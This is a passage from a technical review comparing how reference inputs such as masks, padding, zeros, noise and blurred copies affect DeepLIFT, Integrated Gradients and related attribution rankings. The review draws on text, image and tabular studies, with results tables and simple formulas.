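The choice of output can matter as much as the reference. When Bastings and colleagues explained BERT's probability instead of its class score, the precision of the mask reference fell from .71 to .48 on SST-2 with one planted word, and from .69 to .27 on the toxicity data. If a study changes both the reference and the output, its results can't show which of the two changed the word ranking.

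Bastings and colleagues also tested LIME, which removes random sets of words from a text and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. LIME has no reference input, but it needs a filler for the removed words. In BERT's word-in-context test on SST-2, LIME's precision was .88 with unknown-word tokens and .62 with masks. They suggest this is because the classifiers saw unknown-word tokens during fine-tuning but not masks. If they are right, unknown-word tokens might also be worth trying as a reference for DeepLIFT on BERT, since Integrated Gradients was tested with them only on the LSTM.

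Gradient length found the planted words in BERT almost every time, so this task did not require a reference. Gradient length did much worse on the LSTM, with a precision of .37 for one planted word in the toxicity data.

### Masks or padding in ordinary text

Planting words in a text gives a clear answer, but it makes the task unusually simple because one or two tokens determine the outcome. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) used ordinary film reviews with BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. He measured how much the prediction changed when he masked either the highest-scoring 20% of words or the lowest-scoring 20%.

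Integrated Gradients did much better with masks as the reference than with padding. Enguehard attributes this to how models learn the two tokens. The padding token's embedding is untrained, so it may happen to lie close to some words and far from others. The mask token has to stand in for any word, so ideally it is about equally close to all of them. The test may also have favoured masks if it used the same token to hide words.

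Enguehard's own method, Sequential Integrated Gradients, was much less sensitive to the choice. It scores one word at a time and uses a reference in which only that word is replaced with a filler. Because the scores of a word's embedding numbers add up to the difference in output, the word's total is

score(t) = F(text) − F(text with word t replaced)

Apart from approximation errors, this is the same as occlusion. Masks and padding seem to have similar effects when they replace one word, but not when they replace the whole text. Ordinary Integrated Gradients is therefore probably sensitive to the reference mostly because it runs the model on a text containing only fillers. DeepLIFT also runs the model on such a text, so it may have the same problem. If each reference replaced only one word, DeepLIFT would also give the same scores as occlusion, and it would lose the advantage of scoring all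 words in one backward pass.

Enguehard's main results include DeepLIFT with masks as the reference. On SST-2 with DistilBERT, hiding the top words lowered the prediction by 0.17 when DeepLIFT ranked the words, 0.11 with gradient × input and 0.45 with Integrated Gradients. But he discusses the change from padding to masks only for Integrated Gradients and his own method.

### A study that found little difference

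In their study of psychological text markers, by contrast, Aghababaei and colleagues found that the reference had only a weak effect on performance. They tested Integrated Gradients with their four references (zeros, masks, padding and mean embeddings) on COVID-19 tweets, sentences from IMDb reviews, stories about verbal aggression and very short tweets. Masks were consistently the worst choice, by a small but statistically significant margin, and the other three were about equally good.

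Their measures help to explain why the effect looks so small. *Comprehensiveness* is the change in output after removing a fraction of the words with the largest absolute scores:

C = |F(text) − F(text without the top words)|

*Sufficiency* is the change when only those words remain:

S = |F(text) − F(only the top words)|

A good ranking has a high C and a low S. Neither measure compares one ranking with another. Removing the top 20% of a 20-word text has the same effect whatever order those four words are in. Removing different words can also have the same effect. Suppose four words each add 0.1 to the agency score, and one ranking puts two of them on top while another puts the other two on top. Removing the top two words lowers the score by 0.2 in both cases.

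The references therefore produced rankings of similar quality by these measures, though the order of the words could still differ greatly. In the planted-word test, by contrast, a method lost credit if it ranked another word first. Agency can also be spread over several words in a sentence, so different rankings can score well.

The models also differ, since BERTAgent produces a continuous score and the other two studies used classifiers. But BERTAgent and one of Enguehard's classifiers are both based on RoBERTa, so the type of language model can't fully explain why masks did well in one study and badly in the other.

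Another possible explanation is the model's output for the reference itself. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports a model's output for texts of only masks or only padding. The output was 0.05 for masks and 0.80 for padding at 25 tokens, and 0.07 and 1.12 at 100 tokens. Masks were nearly neutral for that model, but for BERTAgent they were less neutral than zeros. On long texts, padding and mean embeddings were also less neutral than zeros for BERTAgent, yet they did about as well, so a neutral output can't be the whole explanation.

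The same study found a clearer difference between methods than between references. DeepLIFT did worse than Integrated Gradients on all four sets of texts, although it took about a tenth of the time. Aghababaei and colleagues ran DeepLIFT with a single default setting, so their comparison of references does not cover it. The results for masks apply only to models with a mask token, and Madsen and colleagues point out that this excludes autoregressive language models.

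### A DeepLIFT-style method on images

The most direct measurement of how references change a ranking comes from images. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) adapts DeepLIFT to VMamba, an image classifier that scans a picture in four directions and carries information along in a memory. It uses the Linear and Rescale rules and splits products symmetrically. It also has rules for layer normalisation, so missing rules do not distort the comparison.

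They explained 1,000 photographs with each of eight references and compared the rankings with those from an image filled with the average colour. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which has the same scale as Kendall's τ but depends on how many places each item moves. They also measured the overlap between the top 10% of each ranking. This report converts that overlap into the approximate share of top positions in common, which would be 10% by chance.

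| Reference | Difference in class score | Rank correlation | Top 10% in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 8.94 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Black | 8.93 | .11 | 44% |
| White | 8.98 | .22 | 49% |
| Slightly blurred copy | 5.28 | .11 | 22% |
| Moderately blurred copy | 7.76 | .19 | 28% |
| Strongly blurred copy | 8.53 | .30 | 35% |
| Random noise | 8.95 | .26 | 34% |
| Scores averaged over four noise images | 8.95 | .39 | 40% |

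All the correlations are low. The black and average-colour references gave almost the same difference in class score, so DeepLIFT had nearly the same total to divide among the inputs, but the two rankings were almost unrelated. This supports the earlier point that a neutral reference output doesn't determine the order of the inputs. The top of the ranking was more stable than the rest, since the two references shared 44% of their top positions.

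Changing the rules usually affected the rankings less than changing the reference did. Kakati and Puhan tried other ways of splitting a product of three quantities while keeping the total correct, and the new rankings correlated with the original ones at .83 to over .99. One change to how the memory passes scores back lowered the correlation to .54, which is higher than any correlation between references in the table.

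These numbers are not estimates for text. A photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, many of them in areas that hardly matter, and small changes can reorder these pixels, whereas a sentence has perhaps 20 words. Images also allow references, such as blurred copies, that have no obvious counterpart in text. But in text too, a ranking can depend on its reference even when the rules and the total are correct.

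### How much averaging helps

Averaging the scores from four noise images raised the correlation with the average-colour ranking from .26 to .39. Each noise image adds random detail to the scores, and averaging cancels some of it out.

A simple model can estimate how far this improvement could go. Suppose each set of scores consists of a stable part and independent noise, and the noise has v times the variance of the stable part. Averaging over J references then gives a correlation of

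ρ_J = ρ_∞ / √(1 + v/J)

where ρ_∞ is the correlation after unlimited averaging. The two measured values give v ≈ 2.5 and ρ_∞ ≈ .49. This is only a rough estimate from two numbers, but it suggests that averaging would remove the randomness and still leave a large difference between noise and the average colour as references.

*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) supports the first half of this conclusion. It found that SHAP rankings for deep learning models became more stable as the number of references grew. The error from random sampling shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving the error takes four times as many references and about four times as much computation. The study does not determine an ideal number, but it recommends using as many references as possible, perhaps the whole training set, and checking that they are representative.

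For Deep-SHAP on text, a larger sample of reviews should therefore make the ranking more repeatable, but it would not make rankings based on negative reviews match rankings based on all reviews.

### Different rankings, similar test scores

Kakati and Puhan also tested how well the rankings predicted the effect of removing pixels. They replaced pixels with the average colour, starting once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and measured the area between the two curves. A larger area means a better ranking. The first row uses the plain Linear rule, as DeepLIFT does. In the second row, the convolutional layers use a modified rule that gives more weight to inputs that push a unit in the direction it moved.

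| Method | Average colour | Strongly blurred copy | Four noise images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLIFT, Linear rule | 2.05 | 2.76 | 2.79 |
| MambaLIFT, modified rule | 3.75 | 3.74 | 4.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.32 | 2.11 | 2.52 |

The best and worst references were only about 10% apart with the modified rule, compared with about 36% with the Linear rule. The rankings had correlations of just .30 and .39 with the average-colour ranking, so very different orders can do similarly well in a removal test. This helps reconcile the weak effect that Aghababaei and colleagues found with the large changes in the planted-word test.

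Integrated Gradients was far more sensitive, with a score about eight times as high for noise as for the average colour. If the same is true for text, the BERT results of Bastings and colleagues overstate how much DeepLIFT depends on its reference. Testing DeepLIFT on the same planted words would show whether they do.

The test also used the average colour as its filler, which would favour the average-colour reference in a linear model. But that reference scored lowest with the Linear rule, so the advantage does not reliably extend to deep networks.

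### DeepLIFT on tables

In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) changed the reference of DeepLIFT itself, but on tabular data rather than text. Their five datasets covered human movement, credit card fraud, crime in US communities, spam emails and reoffending. They applied DeepLIFT, Deep-SHAP and Integrated Gradients to networks with one hidden layer, replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and measured how far the F1 score of the predictions fell.

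They compared six kinds of reference:

- a constant value
- the row of data furthest from the one being explained
- a blurred copy of the row
- a copy with random noise around its actual values
- random values from each feature's whole range
- an average over a sample of training data

All the methods were very sensitive to the choice of reference. The furthest row and the random values often did little better than a random ranking, while the other four references usually did well. No reference was best on every dataset, and on the fraud data all six did equally well. Haug and colleagues suggest that references work better the more closely they resemble the data.

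This would favour real texts over rows of fillers, but the evidence is mixed. Random noise looks nothing like a photograph, yet it was the best reference in Kakati and Puhan's removal test with the Linear rule. The furthest row in a table is real data but did badly. A real example can evidently be a poor reference if it is an outlier, which is a reason to choose typical reviews as references for a review classifier.

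The good results for a constant reference are harder to transfer to text. Haug and colleagues rescaled the continuous features so that each averaged zero, which made a reference of zeros represent an average row. Its closest equivalent for text would therefore be the mean embedding.
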